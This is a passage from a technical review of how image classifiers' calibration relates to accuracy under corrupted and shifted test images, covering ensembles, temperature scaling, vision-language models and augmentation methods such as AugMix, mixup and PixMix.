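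Even when only the ranking of answers by confidence matters, the more accurate model isn't always the better choice. In *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) compared EfficientNet-V2-XL with a less accurate Vision Transformer on clean ImageNet. If a user kept only the images with the highest confidence, the transformer was over 95% accurate whenever they kept fewer than half. EfficientNet-V2-XL couldn't reach 95% however few images the user kept, because too many of its mistakes were among its most confident answers.

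### Ensembles and effective robustness

Ovadia and colleagues' results suggested that ensembles might have a special advantage on corrupted images. But averaging several networks also improves predictions on clean images, and a single network that does equally well on clean images might do just as well on corrupted ones. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, using the idea of effective robustness from earlier work by Taori and colleagues.

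A model is effectively robust if it does better on shifted images than its clean performance predicts. To measure this, researchers plot the clean and shifted scores of many ordinary models and fit a trend. Let $s$ be a model's error on shifted images and $\hat{s}(c)$ the error that the trend predicts from its clean error $c$. The effective robustness is then

$$\hat{s}(c) - s$$

The same calculation works for any score where lower is better, including calibration error. Suppose single networks with a calibration error of 4 points on the clean test set typically have 12 points on a shifted test set, and those with 6 points typically have 18. An ensemble might score 4 on the clean set and 12 on the shifted set, while each of its members scores 6 and 18. The ensemble would be better calibrated than its members on both test sets, but its effective robustness would be zero.

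Abe and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they compared ensembles, mostly of four networks, with a wide range of single networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. On shifted images, the ensembles had no better error rates, Brier scores or RMS calibration errors than single networks that scored similarly on clean images. In one closely matched pair, an ensemble of ResNet-18 networks and a single wider network were both about 94.3% accurate on CIFAR-10 and about 86% accurate on a newly collected version of its test set. Their Brier scores were nearly identical on both test sets.

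This doesn't contradict Ovadia and colleagues' results. Their ensembles beat the individual networks, and a small ResNet still trailed the ensembles after its width was doubled. Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks that performed equally well on clean images, and the ensembles' advantage largely disappeared.

The evidence is less clear for calibration than for accuracy. Between clean ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a freshly collected test set, the trend accounted for over 99% of the variation in error rate but only about 11% of the variation in RMS calibration error. The models fell into two groups, one much better calibrated on the new images than the other. The ensembles overlapped with the single networks, but the trend was too weak for clean calibration to predict much about calibration on new images. When Abe and colleagues used ECE instead of RMS error, they found too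 little correlation between clean and shifted scores to define effective robustness properly. On the newly collected CIFAR-10 test set, ensembles had some advantage in ECE.

The appendix extends the comparison to ImageNet-C's brightness, contrast, fog and Gaussian noise corruptions, each at severities 1, 3 and 5. At high severities, some single networks departed from the straight-line trend. Ensembles and single networks still overlapped heavily, so there was no sign that ensembles have a separate source of robustness to severe corruption.

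All these tests used calibration on clean images, not accuracy, to predict calibration on shifted images. The study is therefore evidence against a special calibration benefit from ensembles, but it doesn't establish that their calibration follows from their accuracy. An ensemble could improve both accuracy and calibration on clean images through separate mechanisms and still fit the trend.

### Wider surveys find a weaker link

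Wenzel and colleagues studied far more networks, over 31,000 in all. They took nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on datasets ranging from sketches to satellite photographs. They tested each network on clean images, on images from related datasets, and on copies of the clean images with 17 types of corruption at five severities.

Wenzel and colleagues then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that explain why measurements vary together. One factor captured most of the variation in error rate on both clean and corrupted images. Another factor mostly reflected ECE alone, so they concluded that calibration was largely independent of classification error. If calibration had closely followed accuracy across these networks, a single factor should have captured much of the variation in both.

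The factor analysis pooled networks from many datasets, so the paper's own warning about pooling applies to it too. The link wasn't consistent across individual datasets either. On Terra Incognita, a wildlife dataset, better calibration on clean images went with higher accuracy on shifted images, while on a set of satellite images it went with lower accuracy.

Of all the measures in the study, calibration was the hardest to predict on naturally shifted images from results on clean images. Calibration on artificially corrupted images was a noticeably better predictor. But for predicting error rate, corrupted images added almost nothing to what clean images already showed. Corruption benchmarks therefore seem to provide information about calibration that neither clean calibration nor accuracy supplies.

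Galil and colleagues surveyed 523 existing ImageNet classifiers on clean images only. Accuracy and ECE were nearly uncorrelated across the whole collection. Within families of similar architectures, the correlation was usually strong, but its direction varied. ECE got worse as networks in the DLA family grew larger and more accurate, but it improved with size in the XCiT family.

Accuracy and calibration may therefore be related within some families even though their correlation is near zero over the whole collection, and a strong correlation in one family may not hold in another. These 523 models might also compare differently on corrupted images, since Minderer and colleagues found that the effect of model size reversed on ImageNet-C.

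### From many models to one training method

Suppose a new augmentation method improves both accuracy and calibration on ImageNet-C. The trend across existing models gives a typical ECE for the new error rate, but models in a survey usually differ in several ways at once, including architecture, training data and label smoothing. The trend reflects all these differences combined, so it can't show how calibration would change if one method changed the accuracy of one network.

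Training the same network with and without the method is more informative. To evaluate knowledge distillation, which trains one network to imitate another's outputs, Galil and colleagues compared only pairs of models with the same architecture and otherwise identical training. Distillation improved ECE more than the other training methods they examined, including adversarial training and pretraining on a larger dataset. Such comparisons measure a method's total effect on calibration, but not how much of that effect came through higher accuracy.

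The choice of trend can also determine whether a model appears better or worse calibrated than its accuracy predicts. Suppose the new augmentation cuts a ResNeXt-WSL model's error on ImageNet-C from 50% to 40%, and its ECE after temperature scaling from 9.3 to 5 points. At 40% error, the curve for its own family predicts an ECE of 7.4 points, so the model is 2.4 points better calibrated than expected. The ViT curve predicts 3.7 points, which would make the model 1.3 points worse calibrated than expected.

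## Does the link hold for recent models?

Most networks in the 2019 and 2021 surveys were overconfident on corrupted images, so their calibration worsened as their accuracy fell. Some newer networks are underconfident on clean images, and their calibration can improve when corruption lowers their accuracy.

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner compared three such networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three established designs (a ResNet, a ViT and a Swin Transformer). All six were pretrained ImageNet classifiers from a public library. The researchers tested them on clean images, on 95 corrupted sets (19 types of corruption at five severities), and on two sets of unaltered photographs, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them.

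### Calibration that improves as accuracy falls

On clean images, the newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4 points, while the ViT had 81.8% and 3.8 points. ConvNeXt was underconfident, and if this was true in every bin, its mean confidence was about 77%.

All six networks lost accuracy as the corruption grew more severe. ECE rose steadily for the older three but fell for the newer three. This happened because corruption lowered accuracy more than confidence in both groups, which made the older, overconfident networks more overconfident but moved the newer, underconfident ones towards calibration. Some of the newer networks ended up slightly overconfident, but ConvNeXt was still underconfident under severe corruption.

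The natural shifts gave similar results. On ImageNetV2, ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer networks and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones. On the much harder ImageNet-A, the older networks' calibration got far worse, while the newer networks' ECE stayed about the same.

A falling ECE is therefore weak evidence of robustness to corruption. But the starting point is only part of the explanation, because Hekler and colleagues also found that confidence rose less relative to accuracy in the newer networks than in the older ones. This smaller change may partly reflect a smaller loss of accuracy.

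### Why a clean-fitted temperature can backfire

Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on clean images from 9.4 to 1.6 points, but it made EVA's calibration worse on more severely corrupted images. A temperature fitted on clean images raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 points at severity 4 and 3.4 points at severity 5. Three corrections more flexible than temperature scaling, also fitted on clean images, made EVA's calibration worse at those severities too.

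Temperature scaling raises the confidence of an underconfident network like EVA. Corruption then lowers the network's accuracy, so the extra confidence is no longer justified. In the invented example below, the network is miscalibrated in the same direction in every bin, and the temperature fitted on clean images adds nine points of confidence to each.

| Images | Accuracy | Original confidence | Original ECE | Adjusted confidence | Adjusted ECE |
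|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86% | 77% | 9 points | 86% | 0 points |
| Moderate corruption | 70% | 66% | 4 points | 75% | 5 points |
| Severe corruption | 50% | 52% | 2 points | 61% | 11 points |

More generally, suppose a network is underconfident by $u$ points on some corrupted images and the temperature raises its confidence by $d$ points. Its ECE changes from $u$ to $|d-u|$, which is an improvement only if $d < 2u$. The adjustment therefore starts to worsen calibration once corruption has removed more than half of the underconfidence it was meant to correct, well before the original network becomes overconfident.

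This also fits the mixed results on natural shifts. The corrections helped ConvNeXt on ImageNetV2 but harmed it on ImageNet-A, where its accuracy was much lower. They helped the ResNet and the ViT more consistently. Lowering an overconfident network's confidence still helps when corruption makes it more overconfident, although the correction is usually too small.

### How far this contradicts the earlier surveys

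Hekler and colleagues said their clean-image results contradicted Minderer and colleagues' finding that newer designs were both more accurate and better calibrated. The two papers disagree less than it seems about whether calibration follows accuracy on corrupted images, because Minderer and colleagues had already seen the same reversal in the underconfident EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family before temperature scaling.

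The reversal also concerns how each network changes as images get worse, not how networks differ on the same images. On both natural shifts, the newer networks had lower ECEs than the older ones after recalibration, even where recalibration had made some of them less well calibrated. So the link between accuracy and calibration across networks may have held on shifted images, although it reversed on clean ones.

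Six networks are too few to establish a general trend, especially with only one trained version of each design. Minderer and colleagues studied 180, and *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) covers 420, some trained from scratch and others fine-tuned from large pretrained models. The six networks also differed in training. All three newer ones were pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22k collection, and two of them learned by filling in hidden parts of images. Of the older three, only the ViT was pretrained on a comparably large collection. Differences between the newer and older networks may therefore partly reflect how they were trained.

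Two experiments suggest that how a model is trained matters more than its architecture. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt, BEiT, the ViT and the ResNet on photographs of skin lesions, then tested them on corrupted copies. This time ECE rose with the error rate for all four. They concluded that the unusual behaviour on ImageNet came from training, particularly pretraining on large numbers of similar images. The final stage of training could also be responsible, because the fine-tuned networks started from pretrained weights and still no longer showed the unusual behaviour.

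The second experiment, in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026), used a small ConvNeXt trained from scratch to sort ImageNet photographs into 25 broad categories. On new images of familiar kinds, it was overconfident, with 91.3% accuracy and a mean confidence of 95.4%. The ConvNeXt design therefore doesn't guarantee underconfidence, although the task and the size of the network were also different.

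Su and colleagues also tested whether equal losses of accuracy produce equal losses of calibration. They compared corrupted images with undamaged images of unfamiliar subtypes, such as a dog breed missing from the training set. For each corruption, they interpolated between severities to find the severity at which a ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as on the unfamiliar subtypes. Averaged over four datasets, corruption lowered the model's confidence by 17.3 points, compared with 9.9 for the unfamiliar subtypes.

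On the 25-category task, corruption and unfamiliar subtypes each lowered accuracy by about 30 points. Confidence fell by 18.6 points under corruption, so overconfidence grew by roughly 12 points. On unfamiliar subtypes, confidence fell by only 10.8 points and overconfidence grew by roughly 19. The same network can therefore lose the same amount of accuracy but end up with quite different calibration, depending on whether the change makes the image look damaged.

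### Medical images

The medical evidence also points to a partial link. In *CRS-Bench*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied 15 pretrained encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for a classifier. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a simple classifier on its output, using photographs of skin lesions, retinal photographs or chest X-rays. They then damaged the test images with blur, compression, reduced contrast, noise or cropping. They did not test two of the X-ray encoders on retinal photographs, which left 43 encoder-dataset pairs.

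Across the 43 pairs, the correlation between the loss of discrimination under corruption and the loss of calibration was 0.63, so a straight-line fit on one would account for about 40% of the variation in the other. Some encoders still separated the classes well while their probabilities became much less reliable. On skin lesions, for example, ECE rose by 11.3 points for MedGemma and 9.4 for MedSigLIP.

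Lin and colleagues measured discrimination with AUROC, so the 0.63 correlation relates calibration to AUROC rather than to accuracy. For a given disease, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen image with the disease receives a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. It depends only on how the scores rank the images, so it can stay the same while accuracy changes. The correlation also pools three datasets. ECE hardly changed on chest X-rays, where the largest increase was 3.8 points, so differences between datasets may account for part of the correlation.

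On uncorrupted images, the correlation between better discrimination and better calibration varied greatly between datasets. It was 0.76 on retinal images, close to zero on skin lesions, and −0.28 on chest X-rays.

### Satellite and aerial images

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy itself in *Beyond Accuracy*. They tested 16 encoders on four collections of satellite and aerial images, again with the encoder fixed and a simple classifier on top. Eight encoders were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven on everyday photographs, and one used random filters. The corruptions were artificial clouds, sensor noise and motion blur, each at five severities.

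Accuracy and calibration worsened together. Mean accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under clouds at severity 3 and 15% at severity 5, and nearly all the encoders became more overconfident. Both worsened less under motion blur.

The ranking of encoders by accuracy agreed only moderately with the ranking by ECE. Lehmann and colleagues measured this agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In most conditions τ was between 0.4 and 0.6, so the more accurate of two encoders was also the better calibrated in about 70% to 80% of pairs. Under the most severe noise, τ was about zero. Mean accuracy had fallen to 8%, so the encoders differed little in accuracy, but they still differed widely in confidence, and their ECEs ranged from 43 to 94 points.

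Results on clean images poorly predicted calibration under corruption. For clouds at severity 3, τ was 0.27 between clean accuracy and corrupted ECE, and 0.07 between clean ECE and corrupted ECE. Both values are imprecise because there were only 16 encoders, but the agreement weakened as severity increased under all three corruptions.

Accuracy also doesn't explain the difference in calibration between the two main groups of encoders. Under clouds at severity 3, mean ECE was 40 points for encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images and 24 points for those pretrained on photographs, yet the satellite and aerial group was only slightly less accurate under corruption overall. Its internal representations and confidence both changed less when the images were damaged. Lehmann and colleagues suggested that augmentation might be partly responsible, since pretraining on photographs often includes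 blur and colour changes, while satellite pretraining relies more on cropping, flipping and masking. They didn't test this, and the groups also differed in architecture and size.

Temperatures fitted on clean images barely changed the satellite group's average ECE under clouds at severity 3, which went from 40.0 to 40.3 points. But the ECE of individual encoders in the group changed a lot, some up and some down, as the results for four encoders from both groups show.

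| Encoder | Clean ECE | ECE under clouds, severity 3 | Change after clean-fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Tiny | 6.4 points | 9 points | +6.9 points |
| Prithvi | 6.2 points | 59 points | −6.6 points |
| DOFA | 3.9 points | 26 points | +4.3 points |
| ResNet-50 | 3.0 points | 27 points | −2.5 points |

Swin-Tiny and Prithvi had nearly the same ECE on clean images, and accuracies within a point of each other. The most likely explanation for their opposite responses is that Swin-Tiny was underconfident on clean images and Prithvi was overconfident. A temperature fitted to Swin-Tiny would have raised its confidence, which made calibration worse once clouds had lowered its accuracy, as with EVA. Prithvi's temperature would have lowered its confidence, but by far too little to offset the damage from the clouds.

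### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images in words. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two small models on identifying food in degraded photographs from four options. For one of them, Qwen2-VL-2B, stated confidence averaged between 87% and 90% in every condition. In severe low light, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but its stated confidence was still 87%. Its ECE was 65 points, the difference between the two. When confidence is nearly constant, changes in ECE come almost entirely from changes in accuracy.

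Ferdous also fitted a temperature on clean images, where the model was underconfident, then applied it to the degraded ones. This cut the ECE from 9 points to 0.2 on clean images but raised it from 65 to 75.6 in severe low light. The fitted temperature was 0.5, which doubles the log-odds of a stated confidence, so 87% becomes about 98%, which is 76 points above the accuracy. The test used only about 100 images per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a 77-point fall in accuracy is far too large to be due to chance.

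Comparisons between vision-language models show a much weaker link. In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) asked four models questions about photographs. They blurred or cropped some images and supplied misleading documents with others.

| Model | Accuracy under stress | ECE under stress |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 60% | 21 points |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 55% | 16 points |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 49% | 30 points |
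| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 41% | 20 points |

The least accurate model was better calibrated than LLaVA-1.6 and about as well calibrated as InternVL3, the most accurate. All four were between 92% and 95% accurate on clean images with a correct document. However, the averages mix damaged images with false text. The accuracy figures also come from free answers and the ECE figures from multiple-choice questions, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading.

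A method can raise accuracy and worsen calibration on the same shifted images. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) reports this for CLIP, a model that classifies an image by matching it to written class descriptions. Test-time prompt tuning, which adjusts the internal representation of the descriptions' wording for each new image, raised CLIP's average accuracy on four natural variants of ImageNet from 57.2% to 59.8%, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 5.0 to 12.1 points. The tuning favours more confident predictions, so confidence can grow faster than accuracy. These test sets contain natural shifts rather than blur or noise, but the mechanism does not depend on the kind of shift.

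## Do augmentation methods lower calibration error by more than their accuracy gains predict?

Papers on augmentation usually train one network with several methods and test every version on the same corrupted images, so the differences they find come mostly from the training, unlike those in surveys of existing models. Among the few papers that report both accuracy and calibration, the answer depends on the method. AugMix improves calibration about as much as its accuracy gain predicts. Mixup and adversarial training improve calibration much more than accuracy, and PixMix falls in between.

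### How the methods alter the training data

AugMix blends each training image with randomly altered copies of itself and leaves the label unchanged. It also adds a consistency loss, which penalizes different predictions on the original and the altered copies.

Mixup blends two training images and also blends their labels. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020), which warns against adding such methods to ensembles, describes the rule. For images $x_i$ and $x_j$ with labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, and a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the network trains on

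$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

When mixup blends a cat image with a dog image at $\lambda = 0.7$, the label becomes "70% cat, 30% dog", and the network's loss is lowest when it predicts those probabilities. Mixup therefore directly discourages full confidence, while AugMix still trains the network to give one class 100%.

In *PIXMIX*, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) blended training images with pictures that belong to no class. They collected 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that strongly activate particular parts of a network. PixMix takes a training image and, up to four times, adds or multiplies in either one of these pictures or an altered copy of the image itself. The label again stays the same.

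Both papers compare their method with several others. Cutout blanks out a square of each image. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. AutoAugment searches for combinations of image operations that raise accuracy on held-out images. Adversarial training trains the network on images with small pixel changes chosen to make it misclassify them.

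### AugMix and its rivals on CIFAR-10-C

Hendrycks and colleagues tested AugMix and six alternatives on four network designs. The table gives averages over the four. The ratio is the calibration error on corrupted images divided by the error rate.

| Method | Error rate, CIFAR-10-C | RMS calibration error, CIFAR-10-C | Ratio | RMS calibration error, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 29.0% | 23.0 points | 0.79 | 5.7 points |
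| Cutout | 30.2% | 22.5 points | 0.75 | 4.7 points |
| CutMix | 30.3% | 19.6 points | 0.65 | 4.2 points |
| AutoAugment | 26.0% | 17.4 points | 0.67 | 4.6 points |
| Adversarial training | 27.2% | 11.9 points | 0.44 | 11.0 points |
| Mixup | 23.5% | 11.4 points | 0.49 | 13.9 points |
| AugMix | 12.5% | 8.5 points | 0.68 | 3.6 points |

Adversarial training roughly halved the calibration error but raised accuracy by less than two points. Mixup also halved the calibration error and raised accuracy by 5.5 points. AugMix had the lowest calibration error but also by far the largest accuracy gain.

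How much of each improvement could come from accuracy alone? Suppose every confidence stays fixed and a share $\delta$ of all answers changes from wrong to right. If the accuracy of bin $m$ rises by $d_m$, its difference between confidence and accuracy changes by the same amount. The RMS calibration error can then fall by at most the root mean square of those changes. Each $d_m$ lies between 0 and 1, so its square is no larger than $d_m$ itself:

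$$\text{fall in RMS error} \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,d_m^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,d_m} \;=\; \sqrt{\delta}$$

This limit is loose, because a classifier can reach it only if whole bins go from entirely wrong to entirely right. Adversarial training still exceeded it on one of the four networks, the Wide ResNet. The error rate fell from 26.9% to 26.2%, which allows a drop in calibration error of at most $\sqrt{0.007}$, or 8.4 points. The calibration error fell by 17 points, from 27.6 to 10.6. No corrections at unchanged confidence could have produced this improvement, so the accounting reading of "merely follows" fails in this case.

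AugMix lowers calibration error by slightly less than a simple calculation from its accuracy gain predicts. If every bin were equally overconfident, each point of accuracy gained would remove one point of calibration error, so AugMix's 16.5-point accuracy gain would lower the average from 23.0 to 6.5. The actual figure was 8.5. This shortfall doesn't make the calibration gain trivial, because more accurate networks are often more confident too, and the table doesn't include the calibration error of an ordinary network with a 12.5% error rate.

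The ratio column supports the same conclusion, but it is only a rough index because the ratio can fall without a separate calibration gain. If a classifier's confidence stays at 90%, it is overconfident by 20 points at a 30% error rate, a ratio of 0.67, and by 5 points at a 15% error rate, a ratio of 0.33. AugMix more than halved the error rate, yet the ratio fell only from 0.79 to 0.68. With adversarial training, the ratio fell to 0.44 with almost no improvement in accuracy.

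Results also vary widely between networks, which the averages don't show. With standard training, the Wide ResNet had a slightly lower error rate than the ResNeXt (26.9% against 27.5%) but a much higher calibration error (27.6 points against 16.4). Across the four networks with standard training, the correlation between the two measures is only about 0.1, though four networks are too few to establish much. Conversely, on the DenseNet, mixup had almost twice AugMix's error rate (24.6% against 12.7%) but a calibration error only 1.2 points higher.

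### Do mixup and adversarial training just lower confidence?

On clean CIFAR-10 images, networks trained with mixup or adversarial training were much worse calibrated than those given standard training. Mixup networks also had higher calibration error on clean images than on corrupted ones. Underconfident networks such as ConvNeXt show the same pattern, because corruption lowers their accuracy towards their confidence. Mixup networks were right on 94.8% of clean images, so a uniform confidence of about 81% would account for their calibration error of 13.9 points. Overconfidence is a much less likely cause, since their accuracy was only 5.2 points below 100%.

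The simplest explanation is that adversarial training and mixup both lower confidence on nearly all images, as a high softmax temperature would. That would hurt calibration on clean images, where standard networks are only slightly overconfident, and help on corrupted ones. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't report mean confidence, so this can't be confirmed from their tables. Still, the signed confidence gap can't exceed the RMS calibration error, so mean confidence on CIFAR-10-C was at most 84.7% for adversarial training and 87.9% for mixup, compared with at most 94.0% for standard training and 96.0% for AugMix. But the standard networks' mean confidence may have been well below 94.0%.

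Two other results suggest that mixup's effect on confidence depends on the images. In the PixMix experiments, a ResNet-50 trained with mixup had a calibration error of 44.6 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, compared with 19.7 points for standard training at nearly the same error rate. The mixup network was probably very overconfident, because its accuracy was only 38% and underconfidence could hardly produce so large a calibration error at that accuracy. *AGVBench* (2026) reports that every mixup-type method was worse calibrated than plain training at identifying people from images of their veins, and that many were overconfident. AutoAugment and KeepAugment, which alter one image at a time, had ECEs of only 1.9% and 2.3%.

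The AugMix and PixMix papers both trained their CIFAR mixup networks with one fifth of the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) that they used for the other methods. Some of the difference in calibration between mixup and those methods may come from that setting.

### PixMix on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

In PixMix's CIFAR experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues used one Wide ResNet architecture. They trained AugMix without its consistency loss, which needs at least three times the memory. They also included Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about a large set of unrelated images.

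| Method | Error rate, CIFAR-100-C | RMS calibration error, CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 50.0% | 31.2 points |
| Cutout | 51.5% | 31.1 points |
| CutMix | 51.5% | 29.3 points |
| AutoAugment | 47.0% | 24.9 points |
| Mixup | 48.0% | 13.0 points |
| Outlier Exposure | 50.3% | 13.8 points |
| AugMix | 35.4% | 18.8 points |
| PixMix | 30.5% | 8.1 points |

Mixup made 12.6 points more errors than AugMix but was better calibrated by 5.8 points. Its accuracy gain over standard training was only two points, which at fixed confidence could lower the calibration error by at most 14.1 points. The actual drop was 18.2. Outlier Exposure more than halved the calibration error without improving accuracy at all. (The paper's summary table gives slightly different figures for this method, 51.5% and 15.2 points, which lead to the same conclusion.)

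AugMix again improved calibration slightly less than accuracy, lowering the calibration error by 12.4 points and the error rate by 14.6. PixMix lowered the calibration error slightly more than the error rate, by 23.1 points compared with 19.5, and by 19.0 compared with 16.9 on CIFAR-10-C. This excess is too small to rule out the accounting reading, since corrections concentrated in the most overconfident bins can lower an RMS calibration error by more than one point per point of accuracy.

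Variations on PixMix are more informative because they share most of their training procedure. Hendrycks and colleagues tried eight sets of pictures to mix in, including random photographs and several kinds of synthetic image. Error rates on CIFAR-100-C ranged from 30.3% to 37.3%, and calibration error rose by about 1.1 points per point of error rate, with a correlation of 0.93. Taken alone, these experiments suggest that calibration depends almost entirely on accuracy.

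The strong correlation across picture sets doesn't extend to changes in PixMix's mixing procedure. One variant mixed in only fractals and feature visualisations, without altered copies of the training image. Another used visualisations computed from the network as it trained. Their error rates were nearly equal, at 31.1% and 31.4%, but their calibration errors were 6.0 and 12.7 points. Adding CutMix to ordinary PixMix lowered the calibration error from 8.1 to 6.0 points but slightly raised the error rate.

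On ImageNet-C, PixMix cut the RMS calibration error of a ResNet-50 from 12.0 to 6.3 points and the mean corruption error from 78.2 to 65.8. Mean corruption error is a score relative to AlexNet, not an error rate, so we can't subtract one change from the other, but we can see when the two measures move in opposite directions. One version of adversarial training raised the mean corruption error to 92.6 while lowering the calibration error to 10.2 points. On clean images, the same network had a 45.5% error rate and a calibration error of 15.5 points, both far worse than with standard training.

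In the original AugMix study, Hendrycks and colleagues measured calibration on ImageNet-C at each severity. They found that classification error rose as the corruption became more severe, but RMS calibration error with ensembles and AugMix stayed steady. For an overconfident network, steady calibration error means that confidence falls roughly as fast as accuracy. AugMix may therefore do more to correct confidence than the CIFAR averages suggest.

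### Correlations across methods

None of these papers reports a correlation across training methods, but we can calculate one from each table.

| Results | Methods compared | Correlation between error and RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix study, CIFAR-10-C averages | 7 | 0.80 |
| PixMix study, CIFAR-10-C | 8 | 0.90 |
| PixMix study, CIFAR-100-C | 8 | 0.63 |
| PixMix study, ImageNet-C | 8 | 0.80 |

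The ImageNet-C figure uses mean corruption error instead of the error rate. All four correlations are positive, so methods that improve accuracy usually improve calibration too. A correlation of 0.63 accounts for about 40% of the variation in calibration error, and one of 0.90 for about 80%.

These values are very imprecise because they come from so few methods. The seven methods in the AugMix study aren't a random sample, since researchers chose well-known rivals to a new method. Even if they were, a 95% confidence interval around 0.80 would run from about 0.1 to 0.97. The four results also share many methods, so they aren't independent.

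One or two very successful methods can also strongly affect the trend. Without AugMix and PixMix, the CIFAR-100-C correlation drops from 0.63 to 0.44. In the AugMix study, removing AugMix leaves the correlation at 0.80 but raises the slope of the fitted line from about 0.7 to 1.5 points of calibration error per point of error rate. The steeper line predicts a negative calibration error for AugMix, which is impossible. A trend fitted to six or seven methods is therefore a poor basis for calculating any one method's calibration residual.

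### Corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C

An augmentation may do well on a benchmark because its training images happen to resemble the test corruptions. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found that networks trained on images overlaid with shifted copies of themselves, which look something like motion blur, did much better on motion-blurred images, even though their training included no blur. Leaving the benchmark's own corruptions out of training, as AugMix does, doesn't prevent such resemblance.

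Mintun and colleagues tested the idea more broadly by comparing 512 combinations of nine basic operations. They used the internal features of a trained network to measure how close each combination came to each CIFAR-10-C corruption. Closer combinations generally gave lower error. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6.

They then built two new test sets, CIFAR-10-C-bar and ImageNet-C-bar. They chose the ten of 30 new corruptions that were least similar to the existing benchmark, and set the severities so that a network with standard training would do about equally well on the old and new corruptions. On CIFAR-10, the standard network's error rate was 27.0% on the old corruptions and 27.1% on the new ones. The error rate with AugMix rose from 11.1% to 16.0%, so about 30% of its accuracy gain over standard training disappeared.

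Mintun and colleagues measured only accuracy, but the PixMix study also measures calibration and adds a CIFAR-100 version. If a method's calibration gain comes from its accuracy gain, both gains should shrink together on the new corruptions. The table shows the improvement over standard training in points.

| Method | Error rate, CIFAR-100-C | Error rate, CIFAR-100-C-bar | Calibration error, CIFAR-100-C | Calibration error, CIFAR-100-C-bar |
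|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 14.6 | 10.8 | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| PixMix | 19.5 | 15.3 | 23.1 | 22.0 |
| AutoAugment | 3.0 | 5.2 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| Mixup | 2.0 | 2.2 | 18.2 | 18.0 |
| Outlier Exposure | −0.3 | −0.1 | 17.4 | 17.0 |

AugMix lost about a quarter of its accuracy gain and a third of its calibration gain, while AutoAugment's accuracy and calibration gains both grew. We would expect this if their calibration gains came largely from accuracy. Mixup and Outlier Exposure had small accuracy gains to begin with, and their calibration gains hardly changed. PixMix lost a fifth of its accuracy gain but only a twentieth of its calibration gain, so some of its calibration gain probably doesn't come from accuracy. AugMix and PixMix each had similar results on CIFAR-10.

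On ImageNet, the calibration gains survived too. Here the new corruptions come with ordinary error rates, so the two measures are easier to compare.

| Method | Error rate, ImageNet-C-bar | RMS calibration error, ImageNet-C-bar | RMS calibration error, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 61.0% | 20.7 points | 12.0 points |
| AugMix | 56.5% | 15.0 points | 9.2 points |
| Mixup | 55.0% | 13.2 points | 7.3 points |
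| PixMix | 44.3% | 5.8 points | 6.3 points |
| Adversarial training | 68.0% | 15.1 points | 10.2 points |

AugMix and mixup each improved calibration slightly more than they improved accuracy, and adversarial training improved calibration even though it raised the error rate by seven points. Mintun and colleagues had matched the new corruptions to the old ones for difficulty, but the standard network was still much worse calibrated on the new ones, so matching test sets on accuracy evidently doesn't match them on calibration.

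PixMix's result calls for some caution because ImageNet-C-bar, though different from ImageNet-C, may resemble PixMix's own training images. Three of the test set's ten corruptions (plasma noise, concentric sine waves and single-frequency noise) lay patterns over the image, much as PixMix does with fractals. These three account for about 60% of PixMix's accuracy gain there. The paper doesn't break calibration down by corruption, so we can't tell whether they also account for most of the calibration gain.

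### Newer augmentation methods

Ahmad, Morle and Rahimi (2025), in *LayerMix*, introduced a more structured way of mixing fractals into images. They used the same Wide ResNet design as the PixMix study and reported accuracy and calibration error on both sets of CIFAR-100 corruptions. Their results include two pairs of methods with nearly equal accuracy. One of these methods, IPMix, blends images with fractals both as whole pictures and in patches.

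| Method | Error rate, CIFAR-100-C | RMS calibration error, CIFAR-100-C | Error rate, CIFAR-100-C-bar | RMS calibration error, CIFAR-100-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 35.4% | 18.8 points | 41.2% | 22.5 points |
| PixMix | 35.5% | 10.5 points | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| IPMix | 30.8% | 13.0 points | 39.4% | 17.8 points |
| LayerMix | 30.3% | 8.0 points | 37.9% | 11.9 points |
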